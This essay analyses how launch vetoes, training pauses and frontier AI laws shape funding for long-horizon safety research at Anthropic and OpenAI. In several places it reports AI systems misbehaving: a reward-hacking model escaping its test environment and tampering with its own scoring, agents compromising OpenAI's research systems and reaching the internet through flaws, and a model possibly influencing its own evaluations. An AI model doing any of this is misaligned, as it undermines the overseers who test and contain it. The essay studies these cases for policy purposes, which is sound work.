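Anthropic also described early research into why models misbehave. The researchers started with reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing the task properly. They trained a model on 80 real training environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, it broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model did not behave as badly before this training, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment suggests that learning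 to cheat on ordinary tasks can lead a model to do much more harmful things.

This research looks for a cause, which might help with future models. It is also useful now, because Anthropic can remove faulty environments before the next training run. The funding rule would favour such a project because it can produce useful results soon, even if the deeper explanation takes years.

| Measure | Company | When it should pay off |
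|---|---|---|
| Isolated systems and wider monitoring | OpenAI and Anthropic | Within weeks, as paused work resumes |
| Stricter rules for outside testers | Anthropic | At the next round of tests |
| About 150 product engineers moved in April | Anthropic | Within months |
| Training in honesty, safe stopping and distrust of unauthorised instructions | OpenAI | In the next generation of models |
| Research on how reward hacking leads to worse behaviour | Anthropic | In the next training runs, and possibly much later |
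| Compute for understanding how systems reason and act | OpenAI | Not stated |

Neither company's account of its response includes a programme that it expects to produce results only after several generations of models. This is what the funding rule predicts, but it is weak evidence for the rule, because security needed urgent repairs after the attacks and a company without any veto would probably have made many of the same choices. Either company may also have increased its long-horizon research without announcing it.

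Even the short-term effort may not last. Axios quoted the view that how long and how strong it is would depend partly on market pressure, and listed four senior people in safety and related work who had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. An engineer who isolates a network needs the company's support for a few months, while a researcher who began a five-year programme in August 2026 would need it until August 2031, probably under several managers.

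## How a launch veto can take people and compute away from slow research

Birch, the invented company with only a launch veto, could profitably hire 30 more engineers for its chemical-weapons filter. But it can't recruit and train them in a week, so it may borrow the 20 researchers on its five-year programme. A launch veto can therefore increase a company's total safety spending while leaving its slow research with fewer people and less compute.

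### Two tasks in one working week

The economics paper *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this kind of problem, in which an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. One of its examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

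In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure, t₁, and one it can't, t₂. Both draw on the same time and energy, so the worker's cost, C, depends only on the total. The employer pays a bonus of α for each unit of measured effort. Leaving out the fixed wage and errors in measurement, the worker chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise

**αt₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)**

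The worker finds an extra hour equally hard on either task but earns a bonus only for the measured one. Any bonus above zero therefore leads the worker to spend no time on the unmeasured task, t₂. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, so a worker with no bonus still works that amount and divides it between the tasks as the employer asks. If the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay no bonus, even if it can measure the other task perfectly.

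At Birch, t₁ is work on getting the next model through review, and t₂ is research on how to check systems that outperform their checkers. The launch veto acts like a large bonus on t₁. Everyone at the company can see within weeks whether the model passed, and each month of delay costs $200 million. Nobody can tell after three months of research how much closer the theory is. A head of safety who controls both kinds of work, and whose bosses judge her by what they can see, has good reason to put her best people on the review.

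Real tasks usually compete less completely than this. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus simplifies to

**α = B₁ − k × B₂**

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work, and k is the amount of unmeasured work lost for each extra unit of measured work. The table assumes that an extra week is worth 10 to the company if spent on review work and 30 if spent on slow research.

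| What an extra week of review work does to research | k | Best bonus for review work |
|---|---|---|
| Takes half a week from it | 0.5 | −5 |
| Leaves it alone | 0 | 10 |
| Adds a fifth of a week to it | −0.2 | 16 |

If the bonus is negative, the company would gain by slightly discouraging review work, even though the work is valuable in itself. The pressure from a launch veto doesn't vary with k in this way, because a blocked launch costs Birch $200 million a month whether the review takes time from research or helps it.

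The model was designed for wages, not vetoes. Many safety researchers also care more about their research than about launch dates, which makes them harder to redirect than a worker who wants only the bonus. But executives control the budget, and they lose money when a launch is late.

### When reviews and research don't compete

The loss disappears if the two kinds of work don't draw on the same people and money. Holmstrom and Milgrom also considered an employer who can divide many small tasks between two equally able workers. The employer should give one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the hardest. The employer can then reward the first worker strongly without drawing effort away from the second worker's tasks. For an AI company, this would mean having one group for launch reviews and another for long-horizon research.

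A slow research group with its own staff can still be short of compute if it shares a budget with other groups. OpenAI's Superalignment team had its own researchers, but leadership routinely refused its requests for extra compute.

Managers can also borrow researchers "just for this launch". Holmstrom and Milgrom's work on personal business in office hours suggests banning this outright. Many offices ban personal phone calls, partly because a ban is easier to enforce than a rule limiting them to 2 percent of the working day. Such bans make most sense for staff whose main work is hard to measure. Similarly, a company could more easily enforce a rule that long-horizon researchers never work on launch reviews than one that limits this work to 10 percent of their time. The ban would do harm if a launch revealed a fault that only those researchers understood.

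OpenAI's disputed reorganisation of its Preparedness team in July 2026 may have been a move in the opposite direction. The Next Web reported that existing teams took over the team's work. If so, the people who assess catastrophic risks now work alongside staff with other duties, and managers can more easily move people between tasks. The Next Web didn't report which tasks lost time.

### Anthropic's testing schedule

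Anthropic provides the clearest documented case of this competition. The first version of its RSP required a new comprehensive assessment after three months of improvements to a trained model. Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months in October 2024, explaining in the policy's change log that the shorter schedule had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing and improving methodologies".

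This fits the model well, because anyone can check whether a test took place on time, but only an expert can judge whether its method is good. Suppose a full round of tests takes eight weeks. A three-month schedule leaves five weeks before the next round, which is probably too short to develop a new kind of test. A six-month schedule leaves 18 uninterrupted weeks.

In July 2026 Anthropic loosened its timing again by allowing each Risk Report to describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication, partly so that staff wouldn't have to add very recent changes at short notice. It publishes these reports every three to six months instead of with each launch. But every major launch still needs its own tests, and Anthropic launches models more often than twice a year, so its testers probably get far fewer than 18 clear weeks.

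In the change log, Anthropic admits that a safety rule made some of its safety work worse. But the admission is a single sentence, written to justify a looser schedule. The rule hurt work on improving tests, which would have helped with launches fairly soon. Anthropic didn't say that anyone had stopped doing long-horizon research.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR frame the first policies of this kind and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's, has described a similar problem in security. The RSP focused the company on protecting its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and especially on limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He thought those limits were a reasonable choice, but worried that the company had neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

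Karnofsky also gave the most direct warning about diverting staff. He argued that staff who care about safety often do much of the work such a policy creates, and that complying with it may divert them from what should be their main priorities. He described this as a risk and didn't name any research project that had lost staff to it. He had been pushing for a more flexible policy for about a year, so he was not neutral.

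Reviews can take compute from research too. Anthropic's early testing rules included specifics such as using 1 percent of compute to draw out a model's full abilities. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a general duty to match a likely attacker's effort. That is a better standard for safety, but it sets no upper limit. If attackers find a more compute-intensive way to get dangerous answers, testers will need more compute before the launch. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published how much compute, if any, its launch reviews have taken from research.

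### Hurried reviews and departing researchers

The best-known departures of 2026 offer little evidence that launch reviews regularly took researchers away from long-term work. If reviews had done so, some of those who left might be expected to complain about it. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic in February with a letter describing constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew (2026). In September, Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, said both companies were more focused on beating their competitors than on safety.

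Neither man blamed launch reviews in the remarks these outlets reported. The same complaints could arise at a company with no veto, since product deadlines alone can take resources away from research. Current employees may have more specific stories that they are not free to tell.

The transfers that Anthropic made public in 2026 mostly took people from its product teams and from the teams that train and run its models. Moves like these increase release-driven work and reduce work on products and new capabilities. Anthropic could also have moved people from slow research without announcing it, since a company would have little reason to publicize such a move.

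There is better evidence that the reviews are hurried. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its report on the model's abilities and risks at launch in February 2026, includes a section on testing under time pressure. Staff used Opus 4.6 itself to repair the software for its own evaluations and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use this access to influence the tests meant to measure it, and that busy teams may accept code they don't fully understand. It judged that the risk was not significant for this model. The blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the company had not allowed enough time for testing.

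A hurried review doesn't prove that research lost people, and it might even suggest the opposite, because a company that had moved all its researchers onto the review would have had more people to finish it. AI assistance could also protect slow research by repairing software that researchers would otherwise have to repair, but then the evidence for the launch depends partly on the model under review.

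The system card also shows that Anthropic already divides the work roughly as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. Three specialised teams tested the model for dangerous capabilities, and a fourth, called Alignment Stress Testing, looked for weaknesses in their report. Anthropic doesn't say how much time these teams have left for their own research.

### Why a company may prefer not to find danger

A strict launch rule can also discourage research without taking staff from it. If a company has to delay its model once it knows the model has crossed a danger threshold, it may benefit from avoiding research that could show this.

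Suppose Birch can pay $2 million for a study with a 30 percent chance of showing that its new model has crossed a threshold. A delay lasts three months and costs $600 million. The table compares three rules, excluding the cost of the study.

| Rule | Expected cost without the study | Expected cost with the study |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the launch if evidence shows danger | $0 | $180 million |
| Add $20 million of safeguards if evidence shows danger | $0 | $6 million |
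| Delay the launch unless evidence shows safety | $600 million | $180 million |

If Birch has to delay only when it finds danger, the study costs it $180 million on average, 90 times its price. A weaker duty to delay reduces that cost but still gives Birch no financial reason to run the study. If Birch has to delay unless it can show that the model is safe, the same study saves it $420 million. Long-horizon research can have the same effect as this study. For example, a better way to detect hidden goals in models might reveal them in a model that the company is about to sell.

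In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause, it gave a version of this argument. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, summarises it: declaring that a model had reached a high threshold would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it, which could have misled the public about the risk.

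Karnofsky has said that, while working at Anthropic, he saw no plausible way to meet the requirements at the highest thresholds in time without something close to a pause. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities or that the safeguards were on track, but he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

The review of Opus 4.6 shows how much can be left to judgement. One threshold in the RSP was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Opus 4.6 did so well on the standard tests that Anthropic could no longer easily use them to rule this out, so it relied mainly on its staff's impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could replace such a researcher with the supporting software available then or soon. Some thought it could with sufficiently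 powerful software, and in one test experimental software had more than doubled the model's performance. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. According to thezvi's paraphrase, Peter Wildeford found the company's justification flimsy.

But crossing this threshold would have required fairly little extra of Anthropic. The company already had the necessary security, and would also have needed to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Anthropic had promised to write a report to that standard anyway, so that compliance wouldn't depend on the difficult judgement of whether a model had crossed the threshold. The incentive to overlook a crossing should have been much stronger at a higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic admitted that ruling out a crossing of that threshold was "less clear"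 than it would have liked, and said it was investing in further tests and research on the threat.

So Anthropic kept looking for danger even when finding it could have been very expensive. There is no public evidence that Anthropic or any other company cancelled a study because it feared the result. Such a decision would be hard to detect, though, because an executive could say another project was more promising.

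Anthropic responded by making the consequences of an honest answer less severe. Williams and Freund disliked this at first, but came to think it was better than retaining a promise the company would not follow in practice. They noted that the old policy also had an escape clause that let Anthropic go ahead if competitors lacked equivalent safeguards. Using it would have rewarded the company for arguing that its model added little risk, even if that was false.

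They also complained that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", because it still sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. The incentive exists because the company that loses money from a delay also decides whether the evidence calls for one. The complaint suggests a different solution, which is to keep the duty to delay strict but have somebody else make that decision. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. In its current RSP, it says that the best way to apply its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to determine which companies must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

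An outside reviewer still depends on the evidence available. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, which claimed, among other things, that the model very probably couldn't hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR's evidence included that report and the system card, both written by Anthropic. If a company has avoided a worrying line of research, its reviewers may never learn what that research would have found.

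The judge therefore also needs a rule that the company can't launch a model until it shows the model is safe. From October 2024, Anthropic required its staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the case succeeded. If an outside judge decided instead, the requirement would give the company a stronger reason to pay for research that might clear its models, but it would still favour research that finished before the launch.

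### What launch reviews give back to research

Launch reviews can also benefit slow research, which corresponds to a negative k in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula. Researchers who work only with small or artificial models may spend years explaining faults that don't occur in real ones. A review gives them access to a frontier model, records of what it did and a list of things that went wrong.

The assessment of Opus 4.6 is a documented example. Anthropic used automated audits to examine thousands of transcripts and watched the model work in pilot projects inside and outside the company. Staff then did detailed case studies of the odd behaviour they found, such as switching languages unexpectedly and helping to produce junk science. Anthropic also used interpretability tools more to understand particular behaviours. Some of these tools break a model's internal activity into features that people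 can recognise, and others trace how those features lead to an answer. Researchers who want to know whether their tools work on large models could learn a lot from such cases.

A review can also show where existing methods have stopped working. Opus 4.6 scored about 100 percent on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and Anthropic said it could no longer use its current tests to track progress in that field. Karnofsky found that writing a public report on the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons also helped, because staff had to gather information from many teams and saw where the weakest points were.

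None of this proves that long-horizon research advanced because of a launch review. The interpretability tools are mainly an example of research helping a review, and Anthropic doesn't say that its researchers improved the tools afterwards. Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking is a clearer example of real systems helping basic research, but the 80 environments used in it came from training, not from a launch review.

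Researchers also need time to use what they learn. If launch reviews take ten weeks of a researcher's year, the researcher has to be about 24 percent more productive in the other 42 to make up for the loss. Better data might make that possible, especially for someone who studies faults in real models, but this is less likely for a theorist working on systems that don't exist yet. No company has published figures for the weeks lost or the productivity gained.

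## Whether delaying models gives slow research more time

A launch veto might give slow research more time even if it brings no extra people or chips. At Birch, the chemical-weapons filter delays the launch by ten weeks, and the five-year programme on checking stronger systems appears to gain those ten weeks. Whether it actually gains them depends on what the company has to postpone.

### Delays to release, internal use and training

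If a company delays a model's release, customers wait, but staff can keep using the model and training its successor. If it delays internal use, the model exists, but staff aren't yet allowed to use it for work such as writing code for the next model. If it delays training, the model is finished later.

Birch's research needs to be finished before somebody trains a system that outperforms its checkers, whether or not that system is for sale. A delay therefore helps only if it makes such a system arrive later, and delaying a release doesn't do that while training continues. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 but had released a later model, Astra 6.2, by late November, when thezvi's *AI #196* reviewed the news. Sales lost to a delay can slow training a little by leaving the developer less money for chips, but some of those sales may go to a rival, which can then train faster.

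Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary by Tech Trenches, alignment, security and safety staff may use the model immediately, so they get a two-week head start.

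The 14-day wait slows capability research by much less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make them 25 percent faster, 14 days of work with the old model equals 11.2 days with the new one, so they lose 2.8 days. If the new model would double their speed, they lose seven. The wait will slow research more as models become better at research, which is also when a delay would be most useful.

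### How a company's lead limits what it can gain

Suppose, for illustration, that a research programme needs 60 months and the leading developer will reach the dangerous capability in 48, so the research will be 12 months late. The nearest rival is four months behind the leader and will reach it in month 52.

| What the developers do | Capability arrives | Research is late by |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody delays anything | Month 48 | 12 months |
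| The leader delays a release by three months but keeps training | Month 48 | 12 months |
| The leader alone pauses training for three months | Month 51 | 9 months |
| The leader alone pauses training for eight months | Month 52 | 8 months |
| Every developer pauses training for eight months | Month 56 | 4 months |

A pause by the leader alone delays the capability by the length of the pause or the length of the lead, whichever is shorter. If the leader would reach the capability in month 48 and its rival in month 52, an eight-month pause by the leader delays it by only four months. If only a company that is behind pauses, the capability arrives no later.

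A company can also use its lead only once. After the three-month pause, the leader is one month ahead, so a second three-month pause would gain only one month. The leader could rebuild its lead between pauses, but only by moving faster than its rivals, which brings the deadline closer again.

AI companies' leads over their rivals appear to be short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months. If he is right, a single American company can gain a few months at most by delaying a model, and all of them together could gain 6 to 12 months before Chinese developers caught up.

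### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed models in 2026, but the delays affected different stages of development.

| Period | Company | What the company delayed | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of Claude Mythos | About four months |
| Summer, announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
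| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Not published |
| September to 1 October | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after finding that its agents had compromised its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then decided job by job what could resume. On 7 August, it slowed work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity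 risks.

OpenAI said it had not paused all research, training or customer-facing products, and smaller training runs continued throughout the pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest run restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements, while OpenAI still held back some smaller experimental runs. The largest run was for future versions of Astra, so delaying it could have postponed a more capable model, unlike delaying the release of Astra itself.

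In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Beaumont reported at the time that training would resume only when the company was confident it had additional safeguards. Training resumed on 1 October, but the public didn't learn this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

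Anthropic's delay applies to pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large dataset. Amodei said the company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time, but not all of it. The next model may therefore arrive less than six weeks late. Amodei said he will extend the delay if security isn't good enough by January.

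Outsiders can't easily check that delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one generation and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the announced delay would not make the capability arrive any later. There is some evidence against this, because Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had delayed pretraining for more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences.

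All of these pauses are short compared with a five-year research programme. Two weeks is 0.8 percent of five years, and six weeks is 2.3 percent. A company would need 26 two-week pauses to add up to the 12 months in the example, even if no rival gained on it. The four-month hold on Mythos was the longest, but it delayed a release, so it may not have postponed the next capability.

### What the pauses did to safety research

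The example assumes that research continues at full speed while training stops, but safety researchers often need the same models and machines that a pause makes unavailable. The time gained is how much later the capability arrives minus how much later the research finishes. Suppose the leader pauses for eight months, which delays the capability by four months but also stops the research for five. The research then finishes 13 months after the capability arrives instead of 12.

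OpenAI's summer restrictions stopped some evaluations as well as training. The company moved safety and alignment jobs to secure environments first, which limited the damage to safety research but doesn't show that the pause gave researchers extra time. OpenAI said only that the new security standards had caused "delays to frontier research", and didn't distinguish safety research from other work.

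The September pause was shorter but may have been worse for anyone studying how frontier models behave. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that reinforcement learning and internal inference resumed on 1 October. A researcher who needed to run those models could have lost all 11 days, though the pause would not have delayed theoretical work that didn't use them.

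OpenAI used the time mainly to work on containment. Teams of its agents tried to break out of restricted research environments and found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the internet. The company then fixed those flaws. This work made it safer to restart training and is useful to safety researchers who run dangerous experiments, but it has little to do with a theory of how to check stronger systems.

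Anthropic's pretraining delay should be better for research. Staff can still use existing models, and the company can lend safety teams the chips and engineers that the training run would have used. Amodei says he is using the delay partly to move people and resources to safety and security. But the published accounts don't include how much of either goes to research that will take years, and safety work also includes improving the next model's alignment, which is release-driven.

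### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic argued in February 2026 that a company that pauses alone may lose its ability to do safety research. Studying the most capable models requires having them, which takes money, chips and skilled people. If one developer stops while others continue, its models fall behind and it loses customers, then researchers.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei adds that a leading company influences others through a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy good safety practices because employees and customers reward them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the whole field. He still considers a halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic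 would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post put rough numbers on the argument. If a company thinks things are 80 percent likely to go well when it builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60 percent likely when somebody else does, then it should expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely.

The weakness is that every company can make the same calculation. If four companies each believe they are the safest, at most one is right, but all four keep going. The argument from short leads has the same problem. If four developers are within a month of one another, each can truthfully say that pausing alone would gain at most a month, although pausing together for a year would gain twelve months. Tech Trenches made a similar complaint about an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did, calling it "a pledge that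 never has to be kept".

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would, his objection is only to pausing alone, and he should be working to remove that obstacle. If he wouldn't, competition isn't his main reason for continuing.

Anthropic's argument is weak for short pauses, even if its premises are accepted. A company with a four-month lead can pause for three months and still be ahead, with its best models, staff and income largely intact. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding back Mythos, yet the company later raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing. A release delay is a mild test, but this one suggests that a company can give up a good part of its lead and still pay for research.

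The argument is stronger against a pause of a year or more. Even then, it shows only that a company at the frontier *can* do important safety research. OpenAI, for example, was a leading developer when it turned down Superalignment's requests for extra compute. A company that cites its safety research as a reason to stay in the race should be willing to say how much of that research it will fund.

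### Proposals to slow down together

Companies could answer the objection to pausing alone by slowing down together. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means for such a slowdown. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

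Company leaders followed on 12 September, when Amodei published a plan with three steps:

- companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have;
- democratic governments and the industry would work together to control the pace of AI;
- the United States would seek an understanding with China on AI safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports.

Anthropic promised to take the first step regardless of what others did. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours, the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace.

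The second step could give slow research the most time, and it doesn't require a complete stop. In the example, if every developer worked at 80 percent of its normal speed from the beginning, the capability would arrive after 60 months instead of 48, on the same day the research was ready. A modest slowdown that lasts for years can therefore delay the capability as much as a year-long pause, while letting researchers keep using new models as they appear. But companies would have to keep their promise for five years, through changes of management and government, and Anthropic's commitment to pause lasted less than half that long.

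If only American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would eventually overtake them, which is why the third step matters. With American companies 6 months ahead of China, an American slowdown could close only half of the 12-month shortfall, however long it lasted.

Companies would also need a way to tell whether their rivals were slowing down. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and has published its own pretraining improvements by that measure. Outsiders could follow pretraining perplexity, but it wouldn't show progress from reinforcement learning, the stage that OpenAI paused twice in 2026. Outside evaluators could see more, although thezvi says companies have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect trade secrets.

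So far the endorsements haven't stopped companies from training and releasing new models. OpenAI resumed training less than three weeks after the September announcements, and in November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had new models on the market. Amodei now says that only a law would make every company comply. Tech Trenches reports that he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new frontier model to build the next one. By the earlier calculation, if the new model would have doubled the speed of research, the company would lose 30 to 45 days of progress per model. Because the law would also bind its American competitors, a developer could accept the delay without losing its lead to them.

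### When AI systems do the research

A short delay would be worth more if AI systems could do several months of safety research in one month. OpenAI's Superalignment team was relying on this kind of speedup when it planned to build an automated alignment researcher.

Today's systems can do only part of that job. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's research agents became more successful at several levels of difficulty between January and July 2026. But of the completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half still required at least one human intervention, and the agents rarely did high-level planning.

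AI systems can speed up safety research during a delay, but the work people still have to do limits how much. Suppose AI systems can do three quarters of a project ten times as fast as people, while the remaining quarter, choosing questions and judging results, takes as long as before. The project then takes 0.25 + 0.75/10 = 0.325 of its original time, so it goes about three times as fast. A three-month delay would allow as much research as about nine months at the old speed. Even if the automated part took no time, the project would go only four times as fast.

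Automating research changes when a company should pause. If research will go three times as fast in two years, a leading company that uses a three-month lead to pause now gains three months of research, but waiting until then would gain it nine months' worth at today's pace. However, the lead may disappear before then, and a company that has promised to slow down later can break that promise. The AI systems that speed up safety research will also speed up capability research, which leaves less time for safety work. Automation therefore gives safety research an advantage only if safety researchers get enough of it.

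Automating safety research also changes which pauses are useful. When OpenAI stopped internal inference for 11 days in September, any automated safety researcher that depended on those models would have stopped too. Anthropic's 14-day wait helps safety research because safety teams can use a new model while capability teams wait. To help research, a pause would have to keep chips and secure access available for it.

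Reserved compute therefore becomes more valuable than when people ran every experiment. Automated researchers need chips to run, so a team of 60 without chips could not use them. With plenty of chips, a team of 20 could test ideas that would once have needed 60 people. However, in the example, the work done by people rises from 25 to about 77 percent of the project's time once AI systems speed up the rest. Once the team has enough compute, it benefits most from adding another person who can tell a good result from a bad one.

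Judging the results may be especially hard to automate in research on how to check stronger systems. If an AI system proposes a method for detecting convincing but wrong answers, and researchers can't follow its argument, they face the same problem the method was meant to solve. They can test the method on tasks with known answers, but success there doesn't prove it will work where nobody knows the answer. Such a programme might finish its experiments in a few weeks and still need years to establish whether the results should be trusted.

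## Rules and company designs that tie research funding to release decisions

A research programme that needs years to show whether its results can be trusted has to continue through many launches and budget rounds. The main rules for frontier AI don't require any company to maintain such a programme, because they mostly govern how a company handles the risks of its current models. Several other designs come closer to doing so, and one would use the launch veto to enforce a research budget.

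### What laws and codes require

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the framework must describe how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside assessors, and reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house. The law gives no official the power to stop a release, but the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

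SB 53 sets no minimum for safety staff or research. But a company has to comply with its own framework, so it might be able to give a research guarantee legal force by including it in that framework. Suppose Cedar, the invented company, did this with its promise of 20 posts and 8 percent of its compute. Keeping the promise costs $100 million a year, while the maximum fine for a single violation would be $1 million, or 1 percent of what Cedar could save in a year by breaking it. Cedar could also drop the promise lawfully, as long as it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

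New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a very similar framework. Lawmakers dropped third-party audits from the final version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under the act, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*).

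That money pays for administering the act, and the penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day. Still, the clause is a precedent for making a payment a condition of releasing a model. The regulator may also add reporting requirements, so it might not need a new law to ask companies what they spend on long-horizon research.

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires the audits that New York had dropped. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require a yearly independent audit of AI developers' compliance. The framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm expects the three states' similar laws to work as a national standard because developers release their models across the country.

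Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company must publish a high-level summary of the audit within 30 days, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains. OpenAI's 2023 pledge had no such auditor. If Cedar's framework included its research guarantee, an Illinois auditor might have to check it. But LegiScan's summary of the act, *IL SB0315*, mentions no duty to fund research, so an auditor would have little reason to ask about funding at a company that had not promised any.

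Companies can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter contains the strictest release rule of these texts. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a company sets limits on acceptable risk in advance and is supposed to release a model only when every systemic risk is within them. Setting the limits early makes them harder to loosen just before a launch, though the company still chooses them. Under the AI Act itself, the European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

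Measure 8.2 of the code also requires companies, in CSET's summary, to "ensure appropriate resources are available for those in charge" of managing risk. The measure covers staff, money, information and compute, and what is appropriate depends on the systemic risks of the company's models.

An evaluator who needs more chips to test the next model could rely on this measure, but a researcher studying how to check systems that outperform their checkers probably couldn't, because she isn't responsible for managing any current model's risks. A company could make her responsible for the risks of future models, but the code doesn't require this. The duty of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee resources has much the same limit.

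The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

| | Risk procedures | Outside checks | Power to stop a release | Resources for safety staff | Long-horizon research |
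|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Required | The company describes how it uses assessors | None | Not required | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act | Required from 2027 | The company describes how it uses assessors | Only a ban on operating without a filed statement and payment | Not required | Not required |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Required from 2028 | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | None in the summary | None in the summary | None in the summary |
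| EU code | Required of signatories | Outside evaluations, with exceptions | The company must wait until risks meet its own limits | Required, in proportion to the models' risks | Not required |
| White House accord | Internal controls | External auditor | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The state laws don't create a launch veto like the one OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) holds under its agreements with two attorneys general. If governments strengthened all five texts along their current lines, companies would have better risk assessments and more audits, but funding for their long-horizon research would be no more secure.

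### Public research goals

Anthropic publishes its safety goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) requires it to maintain. Anthropic says in the policy that work toward these goals can conflict with immediate commercial priorities.

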